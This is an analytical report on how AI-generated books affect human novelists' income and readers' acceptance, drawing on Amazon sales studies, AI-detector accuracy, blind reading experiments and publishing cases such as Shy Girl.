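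Not every novelist is exposed in this way. Only 23 percent of the writers in Lamb and colleagues' survey wrote full-time. The rest may have had jobs, such as nursing, whose salaries don't depend on demand for commercial writing. Teaching and speaking are harder to replace than copywriting. The writers most at risk are those who make a full-time living by combining fiction with commercial work, and they may be the closest modern equivalent of the ordinary pulp professional.

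### Novels written to order

Some fiction writers work directly for clients. Ghostwriters of romance, thrillers and fantasy write books that appear under someone else's name, often as part of a long series. Pulp publishers bought fiction in a similar way. Street & Smith published Walter Gibson's Shadow novels under a pen name it owned, and could hire another writer to continue the series.

In Study Hall's *Romancing The Robot* (2023), an anonymous romance ghostwriter said she had completed nearly 30 works in almost four years, from short novellas to series about motorcyclists and werewolves. When ChatGPT appeared, her first thought was that it could write her sex scenes.

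Her clients could think something similar about her. The Decoder reports that one romance author used AI to produce more than 200 novels in a year. At the ghostwriter's pace of seven or eight works a year, that would have taken about 27 people. The author would probably never have hired that many, so 27 is not an estimate of jobs lost. But anyone who used to pay ghostwriters to keep a series going now has a much cheaper option.

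The best evidence that clients have not taken this option is that job posts for fiction writing held steady, but that finding dates from 2023, when chatbots struggled to keep a plot consistent over a whole novel. By early 2026 the romance author's software could generate a novel in about 45 minutes. Nobody seems to have published a separate count of fiction commissions since 2023. Upwork's content-writing category, which includes creative work, has continued to fall, but most of it is probably blogs and articles, so its decline is weak evidence about fiction.

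People hired to work on fiction may also use AI themselves. In 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel after readers accused its author of using AI. She denied using it herself but said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier version had done so, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). A person still gets the commission in such cases, but if AI lets hired writers finish books much faster, clients need fewer of them and can argue for paying each one less.

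Ghostwriters of nonfiction have had mixed fortunes. Lazzaro (2026), in *After AI stole his clients, one Big Tech ghostwriter is using AI*, describes one who lost technology clients and is trying to win them back. Gotham Ghostwriters says that AI has made its services more valuable, and that some new clients are "AI refugees" who first tried to write their books with ChatGPT. The agency has an interest in saying so, but its account is plausible for its clients, because an executive who wants a book about her career needs someone to interview her and work out what she thinks. Genre ghostwriters probably have more to fear, because a client ordering the ninth romance in a series needs much less of that help.

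Upwork could settle much of the uncertainty about fiction by publishing how many fiction commissions clients have posted each year since 2022 and what they offered to pay. It could identify these jobs by the skills clients already label them with, such as "ghostwriting" and "creative writing".

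## Are AI-written books taking income from human novelists?

AI-written books very likely take some income from human novelists, at least from those who self-publish romances, thrillers and other genre fiction on Amazon. By mid-2026, books with a substantial amount of AI text made up about a fifth of the sales of recent self-published genre fiction. It is much less certain how much of that money would otherwise have gone to human writers.

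A self-published novelist uploads a book, sets a price and earns a share of each sale. She has no client who could replace her with a chatbot. The main threat to her income is that AI-written books will dilute her sales, because other people can now generate a novel in an afternoon and publish it the same way.

### Coral Hart's 200 romances

The romance author who produced more than 200 novels in a year with AI is a South African who calls herself Coral Hart. She had already published with Harlequin and Mills & Boon. *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that before AI she released 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names and also worked as a ghostwriter. At an average of only 40,000 words each, her 200 romances of 2025 would total eight million words, four times Max Brand's annual output for the pulps in his best years.

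The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) describes Hart's method. She writes the concept, character details and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book. She uses several models, including ChatGPT for dialogue and Claude for story structure. She runs the draft through AI again to repair the plot and catch slips such as a character whose eyes change colour. Finally, a human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

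Hart's 2025 romances sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book, and earned her a six-figure sum, by her own account in Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. If she made $100,000, each book earned her about $500. A novelist who took six months over each book would earn $1,000 a year at that rate and would have to find other work. Hart could make a good living because each book took her so little time.

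In October 2026 she said she had published 371 titles since February 2025, sold more than a million books by her estimate, and earned more than $1 million so far that year. These figures are much larger than her earlier ones and hard to reconcile with them. If the million covers only her AI books, she sold about 19 times as many copies in under ten months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, with fewer than twice as many titles. The million may include books from earlier in her career. Some of the money may have come from teaching, since her business has trained several hundred people in her method.

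Publishing quickly helped authors on Amazon even before AI. Hart told The Guardian that Kindle's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, and that she knew of some who hired more than a dozen ghostwriters (Slashdot, *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). AI lets an author match that pace, or far exceed it, without paying ghostwriters.

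High volume doesn't guarantee sales. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy. Johns tries to produce ten new books a week, the most that Amazon allows. That limit, equal to 520 books a year, would not have restricted Hart's output.

One producer on Hart's scale hardly affects any other writer's income. If all 50,000 of her sales had been taken from 10,000 other romance writers, each would have lost five on average. The effect on novelists' income depends on how many AI-written books there are and how many copies they sell in total.

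### AI text in 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured both. Their random sample contained 14,419 self-published genre fiction e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily Amazon sales figures through June 2026. They left out books that never ranked in Amazon's top 1.5 million, so the sample excludes the AI books that almost nobody bought.

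The researchers obtained the full text of every book from authors, libraries or Amazon, and used an AI detector to sort the books into three groups. The table shows each group's sales in the first three months after release, including pre-orders.

| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
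| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book in the bottom row earned about half as much as the average book with no AI text. None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

The table understates AI books' current share of sales because it covers the whole period since 2023, and there were very few AI books at the start. By the second quarter of 2026, books with more than 25 percent AI text made up about 20 percent of sales, and books with some AI text, but no more than 25 percent, made up about 19 percent. Books with no AI text had fallen from nearly all sales to roughly 60 percent.

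AI books have also reached the top ranks within the sample. Each week the researchers ranked the sampled books in each genre and kept the top 25. Books with at least some AI text held almost none of these places in early 2023 and about 40 percent by the second quarter of 2026. These rankings differ from Amazon's bestseller lists because the sample contains only a fraction of the books on sale and almost none from traditional publishers.

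A few of the AI books sold extremely well. Before Amazon took its share, readers paid $643,000 for the 80,431 copies the most successful one sold in its first year, and $1.7 million for eight books under a single pen name. These sales suggest that AI books can make money through a handful of hits, and not only through hundreds of small sellers like Hart's.

Most writers who tried AI did not become high-volume producers. Of 824 pen names that released a book with substantial AI text, 311 published more per month afterwards than before. That count is inflated because some of them had no earlier book in the sample, so any further release counted as an increase. Among the 385 that later released more AI books, the most prolific quarter of pen names produced about 60 percent of those later books. Output is probably even more concentrated among individual writers, since the researchers would have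 counted someone like Hart as 21 separate authors.

The bestselling AI novels appear to closely resemble existing genre fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in no more than five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a large sample of the web, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". These phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books without AI text, and 19 percent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The overlap suggests that the AI novels compete for the same readers as human-written romances and thrillers, though it doesn't prove that the software copied any particular book.

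### How the detector works

Authors have to tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, but Amazon does not tell buyers, so researchers need a detector to identify these books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) explain this disclosure policy in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the other major study of the book market. Both studies used Pangram, a commercial detector.

Chakrabarty's team ran each novel chapter by chapter through Pangram, which divides text into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages with any label other than "Human Written". For example, a novel with 60 flagged passages out of 200 scores 30 percent and goes into the group with the most AI text.

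A person may therefore have written most of a book in that group. The score probably also counts some passages that an author wrote herself and then revised with AI, since Pangram rates AI assistance too. Books with more than half their text flagged make up 15.0 percent of titles, 7.9 percent of sales and 7.1 percent of revenue. Their share of sales is about a third smaller than the share in the table's bottom row.

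Pangram's reported error rates are very low, but a novel has many passages that could be misclassified. In tests on 566,745 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged about 4 in every 10,000 human texts and missed about 14 in every 10,000 AI texts. If each passage has a 0.04 percent chance of a false flag, a human novel of 300 passages has about an 11 percent chance of at least one. Some of the books with "up to 25 percent" AI text therefore probably contain none. A human novel would need more than 75 false flags to land in the top group, which is practically impossible unless Pangram consistently misclassifies that author's style.

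Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, nearly all published before ChatGPT came out, and it found AI in almost none. Pangram evidently rarely mistakes human writing for AI in real books, as well as in its developer's tests.

Undetected AI text is a more serious problem. Hart pays a proofreader to remove the signs of AI, and if Pangram flags none of a book's passages, the book counts as human. Suppose such hidden AI books made up none of the "no AI" group in 2023 and 10 percent of it in 2025, and earned half as much on average as the group's other books. The group's average revenue would fall by 5 percent even if no human novelist had lost any income. The bias would be smaller if well-disguised books sell better than other AI books, which seems likely.

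### More books and less money for each

Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that AI books dilute the market, a finding that could matter in copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In their sample, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling book therefore fell 54 percent.

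The number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold, less than revenue did, so readers paid about 22 percent more per copy. The influx of cheap books does not seem to have lowered prices. Authors earned less per title because each title sold fewer copies.

Much of the 54 percent fall would have happened without AI, however, because novels tend to earn most of their money soon after release. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book in it was new in the first quarter and most were old by 2026.

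In a hypothetical market, 100 new books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, the books earn $10,000 in total. In the thirteenth, the 100 new books again earn $10,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $24,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, so average earnings per book have fallen from $100 to about $26, even though each new book still earns $100 in its first quarter.

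For the same reason, the 8.9-fold rise in revenue overstates how much more readers spent on self-published fiction in 2026 than in 2023. In early 2023 they were buying mostly older books, which the sample leaves out.

The researchers' second comparison avoids this problem by counting only pre-orders and sales in the first 90 days after release, so that every book has the same time on sale. Revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, and rose by 35 percent in the other, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror.

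The most important result in the study is that new books without AI text were also earning less. The average therefore did not fall only because thousands of weak AI books had joined the count, which would not have reduced human novelists' income.

Changes in who writes without AI probably worked against this result. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors whose earlier books had attracted fewer readers were more likely to take up AI. As those authors left the group writing without AI, the group's average should have risen.

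Chakrabarty and colleagues see the rise in fantasy and horror as further support, because AI reached that genre later and to a lesser extent than the others, and a general slump in book sales would have hit fantasy writers too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on one genre out of eight, and fantasy may have become more fashionable.

Revenue per book rose in 2024 in all three groups, including the books with no AI text, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. AI books were already spreading quickly in 2024, so dilution cannot have been the only thing affecting sales. Whatever raised revenue in 2024 may have faded in 2025 and caused part of the fall.

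The study also compares genres and months with few AI books to those with many. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63 percent where AI books were most common. Human authors clearly lost visibility, but this is weaker evidence of lost income than it seems. An AI book that enters the top 25 pushes another book out, even if that book sells as many copies as before. The months with the most AI books are also the most recent, and other things had changed by then.

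The researchers describe all these comparisons as observational and do not claim to prove that AI caused the fall in revenue. Other researchers cannot easily check the sales figures, because the agreement with the publisher prohibits releasing them. Publishers could also benefit from evidence that AI harms the book market, although the researchers, not the publisher, chose the books and did so without looking at their content.

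### Kindle Unlimited

Human authors lost the most ground in genres where many books are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription. There are two reasons to expect this. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author, so an AI book has a better chance of finding readers. And authors in the programme are paid from a shared fund according to how many pages of their books subscribers read, so one author's gain can directly reduce another's pay.

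If the fund holds $1 million in a month when subscribers read 200 million pages, all by human authors, it pays half a cent a page. An author then earns $1.50 each time someone finishes her 300-page novel. If AI books add 50 million pages of reading and the fund stays the same, the rate drops to 0.4 cents. The author now earns $1.20 per reader, a fifth less, even though she has as many readers as before. If subscribers instead read the same total but give 50 million of their 200 million pages to AI books, the rate stays at half a cent, but human authors together lose a quarter of their income from the fund. Amazon could prevent the first kind of loss by adding money to the fund.

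Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the genres with the most books in Kindle Unlimited to those with the fewest. Books with no AI text outsold AI books in both groups, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited books. The difference for revenue was almost the same, at 8.4 points. The calculation adjusted for the number of AI books in each genre and for the month.

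This is weak evidence that the subscription itself made the difference. The comparison covers only eight genres and leaves out the middle ones, so any other difference between the two sets could have produced the result. For instance, readers of the genres that dominate Kindle Unlimited may read several books a week, and so come across AI books more often however they pay. The sales figures also don't separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, so they can't show whether authors' pay per page has fallen.

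### Established authors kept publishing

Reimers and Waldfogel's findings are less worrying. They studied e-books of every kind on Amazon, including nonfiction, and have revised their paper more than once. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The table gives the yearly totals from the May 2026 version. The last column is calculated from the other two.

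| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | New e-books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | almost none | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Nearly all the growth came from books with AI text, while the number without it stayed fairly steady. Releases grew less in fiction than in travel, where the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many as the busiest month of 2022. Romance and mystery had about three times as many, and science fiction and fantasy had two and a half times as many.

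The economists had no sales data, so they used the number of reader ratings as a substitute. AI books had about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, mostly because less successful authors used AI more. Among books by the same author in 2025, those with AI text had about 29 percent fewer ratings than those without.

They also ran Pangram on only the first thousand words of each book. This would miss a book whose writer wrote the opening and had a chatbot write the rest, so some AI books must have been counted as human. But the share of books Pangram flagged closely matched the growth in releases since 2022, so the totals are probably about right.

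The economists' estimate of how much readers gained from AI has fallen sharply. They measure the gain as consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. The first version of the paper, in January 2026, suggested that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. A later calculation, reported in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), put the gain at about 5 percent, or 10 percent if releases stayed at their peak. The May version estimated that AI books had added 0.4 percent to the value of new books released in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest. The estimates measure slightly different things, since the first was for a future market that had fully adjusted and the May version counted only what AI books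 had added so far.

Conversable Economist, an economics blog, argues that even a modest gain is welcome if readers can easily ignore the bad books. Its author reads many mysteries of middling quality and thinks AI could have improved some of them. But many working novelists sell books in that middle range. Each time a reader buys an AI mystery instead of a similar human one, the human author loses the whole sale, so novelists could lose a good deal of income even though readers gain very little.

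The economists' most encouraging finding for novelists is that authors who were active before ChatGPT have kept writing. They counted all 479,650 e-books released from 2008 to 2025 in eight small categories, including fantasy and mysteries with female detectives. Authors who had started between 2010 and 2022 kept up their usual output until the middle of 2023 and published more from 2024. According to the latest version, the extra books came from AI, and the number these authors produced without it held steady. Stock photographers, by contrast, cut back on human-made pictures within months.

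But novelists can publish as much as before and still earn less. If a novelist published two books a year and earned $3,000 from each in 2023 but $2,400 from each in 2025, her annual income would fall from $6,000 to $4,800. She may carry on because she has another job and never wrote mainly for money. She may even write more to make up the loss, as Harry Whittington did with his monthly paperbacks.

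The average human-written book received about as many ratings in 2025 as before ChatGPT, adjusted for the book's age. This second finding is harder to reconcile with dilution, because human authors would not be losing income if they were selling as many copies of each book at the same prices.

There are several reasons to trust the revenue figures more than the ratings about novelists' income. Ratings are only a rough guide to sales, particularly for new books. The books of 2025 had been on sale for about fifteen months at most when the economists collected the data, so they had to estimate how many ratings each would have after six years. Their average also combines novels with cookbooks and travel guides, and it gives a lot of weight to the many books that hardly sell, whereas authors' total income depends mostly on the books that sell well. Still, the steady ratings are a reason to doubt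 that human authors' losses have been very large across the whole book market.

### How much income could novelists be losing?

Sales figures for mid-2026 give a rough estimate of the loss in self-published genre fiction. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up about 20 of every 100 sales. If each of those sales replaced a sale of another book in the sample, other authors sold 80 copies instead of 100, a loss of 20 percent. If half were extra sales, other authors would have sold 90 copies without the AI books, so their loss is 11 percent. The loss could be lower still if AI books mainly took sales from older novels outside the sample, but then their authors lost the money instead.

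Some of this money went from novelists who don't use AI to novelists who do. Hart was a working novelist long before she used AI, and other established authors now publish AI-written books alongside those they write themselves.

Novelists with traditional publishers are probably losing less so far. An advance is safe once the author has signed the contract, and bookshops and reviewers still choose which books to promote. But neither study measured these authors' income, and publishers base the next advance partly on how the last book sold.

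For most novelists, a loss of 11 to 20 percent would be a small sum. The median fiction income in the 2024 survey of American writers, $1,500, would fall by $165 to $300. A full-time self-published novelist earning $50,000 would lose $5,500 to $10,000 a year, and full-time self-published novelists are also the most likely to depend on Kindle Unlimited and on releasing books quickly.

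## Do readers accept AI fiction in place of human fiction?

Pulp readers who gave up *Western Story* for comics or television knew what they were getting instead. Someone who buys an AI-written romance usually doesn't know that AI wrote it, since none of the 14,419 novels in the study of self-published fiction disclosed any AI text. Their sales show that people will buy AI fiction, but not that they would choose it knowingly. That depends on whether readers can tell who wrote a story and whether they mind once they are told. Honest labels would protect human novelists if readers can't tell but do mind, and wouldn't help much if readers don't mind.

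### Blind tests

PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test that the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran on his blog in August 2025. He posted eight stories of about 350 words each and asked visitors to rate them and guess who wrote them. ChatGPT had written four. The others were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Votes per story ranged from about 3,000 for the first to 1,129 for the last. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that the majority was right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two. Visitors also rated the AI stories higher on average, and their favourite was an AI story. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

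Lawrence says the test wasn't rigorous. The novelists were used to writing long series, and he expected that human writers would win easily if the stories were 20,000 words long.

Psychologists at Villanova University got a similar result under better controls in *Bot or not* (2026). They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to a news report copied to the Literature & Latte forum. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. In two further experiments, 905 people read a story of each kind and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. Holloway points out in *News Summary* that people who rated themselves experts on AI did better than chance, but self-rated experts on literature did not. With only three stories on each side, the higher ratings may partly reflect which human stories the psychologists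 picked.

In the most demanding test, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which were by AI. No writer judged their own work.

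The researchers first gave the models only instructions and a few examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The table shows how often each group of readers chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompted AI were converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Passage by | Judges | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
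| Prompted AI | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted AI | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned AI | General readers | 80% | 70% |

The paper describes the trained writers' preference for human work over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, which makes the gap sound larger than it was. The figure comes from an odds ratio, which divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's and so squares the difference. If AI wins one pair in three, its odds are 0.5 and the human's are 2. The ratio is then 0.25, which looks like a fourfold preference although the human won only twice as often. In the test, the human passages won on quality a little under three times as often. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a bigger gap from a contest of the same design, with expert judges preferring the human passage in 82.7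 percent of cases. After the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its passage in 62 percent. In interviews afterwards, some of the writers who had judged the passages were badly shaken to learn that they had chosen the AI's.

Prompted AI therefore already satisfied general readers, but trained writers could see its faults, particularly its clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of those faults. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the writers would have charged for a novel of that length. The $81 excludes the considerable work of turning raw text into a novel.

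Imitating another author is also an odd test of a novelist, because few novelists do it for a living and it suits a model that has just been trained on all of that author's published work. But a client who wants the ninth book in a series is asking for much the same kind of imitation.

Fine-tuning may also make the sales figures for AI books less reliable. The AI detector Pangram detected 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. If any self-published authors fine-tune models on their own earlier novels, the study of 14,419 books probably counted the resulting books as human-written.

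### Newer models and longer stories

Most of these tests used models that were several generations old by the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a blind test of short stories by a 2026 model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Lawrence's two rounds come closest to measuring it, and they suggest that AI overtook established novelists at very short fiction between 2023 and 2025. Newer models are very unlikely to be worse at it.

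Length is a bigger gap in the evidence, because someone can enjoy 350 words by a writer she would abandon after fifty pages. In 2025 Lawrence thought AI could not yet sustain a long story by itself, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues. Sales of AI novels a year later suggest that many readers find them good enough at full length, though most of those books probably had some human help with plotting or editing.

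Blind tests of single stories also can't show whether readers who prefer one AI story to a human one would tire of AI fiction after reading several. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories explain their themes more openly than human ones, keep to a single plot line and leave fewer loose ends. A human mystery might open at the funeral and work backwards, while an AI version goes from the first clue to the solution. In a study by Xu and colleagues, cited in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), plot elements recurred across a model's stories, whereas human plots were rarely duplicated.

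### Knowing that AI wrote it

Other researchers have given people the same text with different labels, so any difference in ratings must come from what readers believe about the author. The largest such project included 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 scored about 4.7.

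Readers rated a story slightly lower when they believed AI had written it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers tried to remove this penalty by varying the kind of story, praising the software's abilities and giving it a name and gender, none of which reliably worked. Readers marked a story down just as much when they believed a person had written it with AI as a tool, which is bad news for novelists who use AI openly. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers thought the writing less authentic.

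In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed each person one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and credited it to a human, an AI or nobody. They found no reliable difference in ratings among the 254 people included in the analysis. The average score was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a drop of about 4 percent. That is close to the penalty in the larger project, and the experiment had too few readers to detect an effect that small, so the two results don't conflict.

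Readers' guesses about the time spent writing differed far more. They typically estimated 148 minutes when the story was credited to a human author and 6 minutes when it was credited to AI. With no author named, the estimate was 75 minutes, so most people presumably assumed a person had written it. Within each group, readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

Even a small penalty for an AI label can change which story a reader prefers. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing human and AI texts chose the AI text 47.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5 percent when the researchers swapped them. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the Villanova readers likewise gave their highest ratings to AI stories they believed were human. An author who uses AI therefore has good reason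 not to disclose it. But correct labels only brought the AI text roughly level with the human one, since readers still chose it almost half the time.

### What readers pay

Readers can rate a story without spending any money. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether dislike of AI affected what people would pay. The researchers had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 people. They told half that ChatGPT wrote it and let the rest think Brown did. Halfway through the story, they stopped and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending.

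Readers had good reason to offer exactly what the ending was worth to them. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the ending at the drawn price rather than at her own offer. A reader who valued the ending at 20 cents but offered 10 would miss it if the price was 15. If she offered 30, she might have to pay 25.

The group who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But their average offer was only 0.2 cents below the other group's average of about 18 cents. They also spent about as long reading and were willing to do as much typing work to reach the end. More than a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to those participants' offers either.

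This is the best evidence that readers' stated dislike of AI fiction drives few of them away, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Readers whose opinion of the story was one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, the AI label should have lowered the average offer by about 1.3 cents, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The readers were also already halfway through the story, and someone curious about an ending may pay for it whoever wrote it. Readers see a label on a bookshop page earlier, when they can easily choose another book.

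### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Actual customers are rarely told whether AI wrote a book, but some suspect it did. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of these reviews, 4.4 percent alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI and below 6 percent in each of the other seven categories. All the books were non-fiction, in which readers can point to a wrong fact or a photograph of the wrong plant, so the figures may not apply to novels.

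Dibia found no sign that suspicion of AI use hurt sales. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 in their bestseller lists, slightly better than the median of 7.0 for the rest. But the sample was almost bound to produce this result, because a book whose sales had collapsed because of suspicion would no longer be on a bestseller list.

Human authors may have more to fear from such reviews than people who publish AI books do. Reviewers called two books AI-generated even though they were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers are starting to use "AI-generated" to mean dull, and an author cannot easily disprove the label.

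### *Shy Girl*

Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl*, by Mia Ballard, in 2026. Ballard had published it herself in February 2025, and it had good early reviews and thousands of ratings on the book site Goodreads before many readers began to suspect AI use, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette's British arm published it that autumn and sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. An American edition was due the following spring.

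Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had complained for months about the prose in Ballard's book. Hachette acted only when The New York Times brought it evidence that much of the book was AI-generated. Within a day, Hachette had cancelled the American edition and decided to discontinue the British one, although Ballard denied using AI herself.

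The episode is better evidence of what publishers fear than of what readers will tolerate. Plenty of people enjoyed the book while they thought a person had written it, as in the label experiments, and Hachette put up with the complaints until a newspaper was about to report them. Dropping a book with 1,800 sales also cost Hachette little. According to a report linked in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), other authors have since lost deals after similar accusations, including one who lost a $2 million deal and says he is innocent.

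In Marketplace's *The publishing industry's AI battle* (2026), Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers publishing, describes readers as "not well-disposed to AI", though the biggest publishers all use it in their own operations. She says publishers are trying to work out the level of AI assistance at which "we could lose more money than we stand to make". For now, publishers' caution protects novelists with traditional publishers from AI competition, whatever readers would accept, but it also exposes those novelists to false accusations of using AI.

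### Certifying human authors

The Authors Guild offers a "Human Authored" mark that writers can put on books they certify as their own work. Nobody seems to have measured whether it raises sales. Abel and Johnson noted at the start of 2025 that nobody had studied how AI labels affect sales, and nobody appears to have done so since.

The experiments suggest that the mark is worth little at present, because most readers already assume that a person wrote an unlabeled story. It could become more valuable if readers start to suspect every unfamiliar author of using AI. They would also have to notice it, and 43 of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be, minutes after seeing a story with or without a label.

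### Will readers keep paying more for human authors?

There is a reasonable case that readers will keep placing a higher value on human authorship. Of the people in Abel and Johnson's experiment who said they would pay more for human writing, 81 percent said it was more meaningful and 64 percent cared about writers' livelihoods. Better software doesn't remove either reason. Handmade goods still sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well. The experiment also measured private decisions, whereas people often buy novels to give as presents, discuss with friends or have signed.

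This case is strongest for literary fiction, novels that draw on the author's own life, and any author with a devoted following. Robin Hobb's readers want her next novel, not a competent imitation. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), Johnson said he thinks AI now matches or surpasses amateur writers but probably won't catch up with expert ones soon. The fine-tuning results cast doubt on his prediction about experts for short passages, but they don't show whether it holds for whole novels.

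The premium on human-written fiction may shrink, because it seems to have little effect on readers' behaviour and varies with their opinion of AI. Readers who felt positive about AI were about as willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written as one labelled as human-written, so the premium should shrink if more people come to feel that way. But readers who keep buying disappointing AI books could well become more hostile to AI, and the largest set of label experiments ended in June 2024, before AI books were common.

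Romance, thrillers and other series fiction fit this second case better, particularly on Kindle Unlimited, where trying an unknown author costs nothing extra. Readers of these books have often cared more about the series than its author. Probably few readers of the Shadow novels knew or cared that Walter Gibson wrote most of them.

Beginners are in the weakest position in any genre because they have to win over strangers who can't tell their stories from an AI's, and who may have already read and liked similar AI stories. Established novelists can rely on readers who already know them and know that they write their own books.

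## How is AI affecting the magazines that still buy short fiction?

The pulps gave beginners a place to learn while earning a little money. A few of their successors still buy stories from strangers, but they had little to spend long before language models arrived. So far, these magazines have mostly lost time to AI, and the writers hurt most are those the editors don't know.

### What was left of the market

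*Astounding*, the science fiction pulp that Street & Smith turned into a digest in 1943, became *Analog* in 1960 and is still published. Liptak's *Table of Contents, September 2026* (2026), from a newsletter about science fiction, lists more than a dozen stories in *Analog*'s September/October issue. In 2025 a new company, Must Read Magazines, bought *Analog* and the other two surviving digests, *Asimov's* and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*.

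Sales of fiction magazines had been falling for decades before ChatGPT was released in 2022. In 1928 the publisher of *Amazing Stories*, the first science fiction magazine, said he was printing 150,000 copies a month and often selling no more than 125,000. By 2000 *Analog* was the only printed science fiction magazine in English with a circulation above 40,000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *SF Magazines*. In 2012 *Analog* had a circulation of 27,803 and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* had 11,510, according to figures Haddon collects in *On Writer's Pay, Circulation and Short Story Magazines, part one*. *Analog* had lost at least 30 percent of its circulation in those twelve years.

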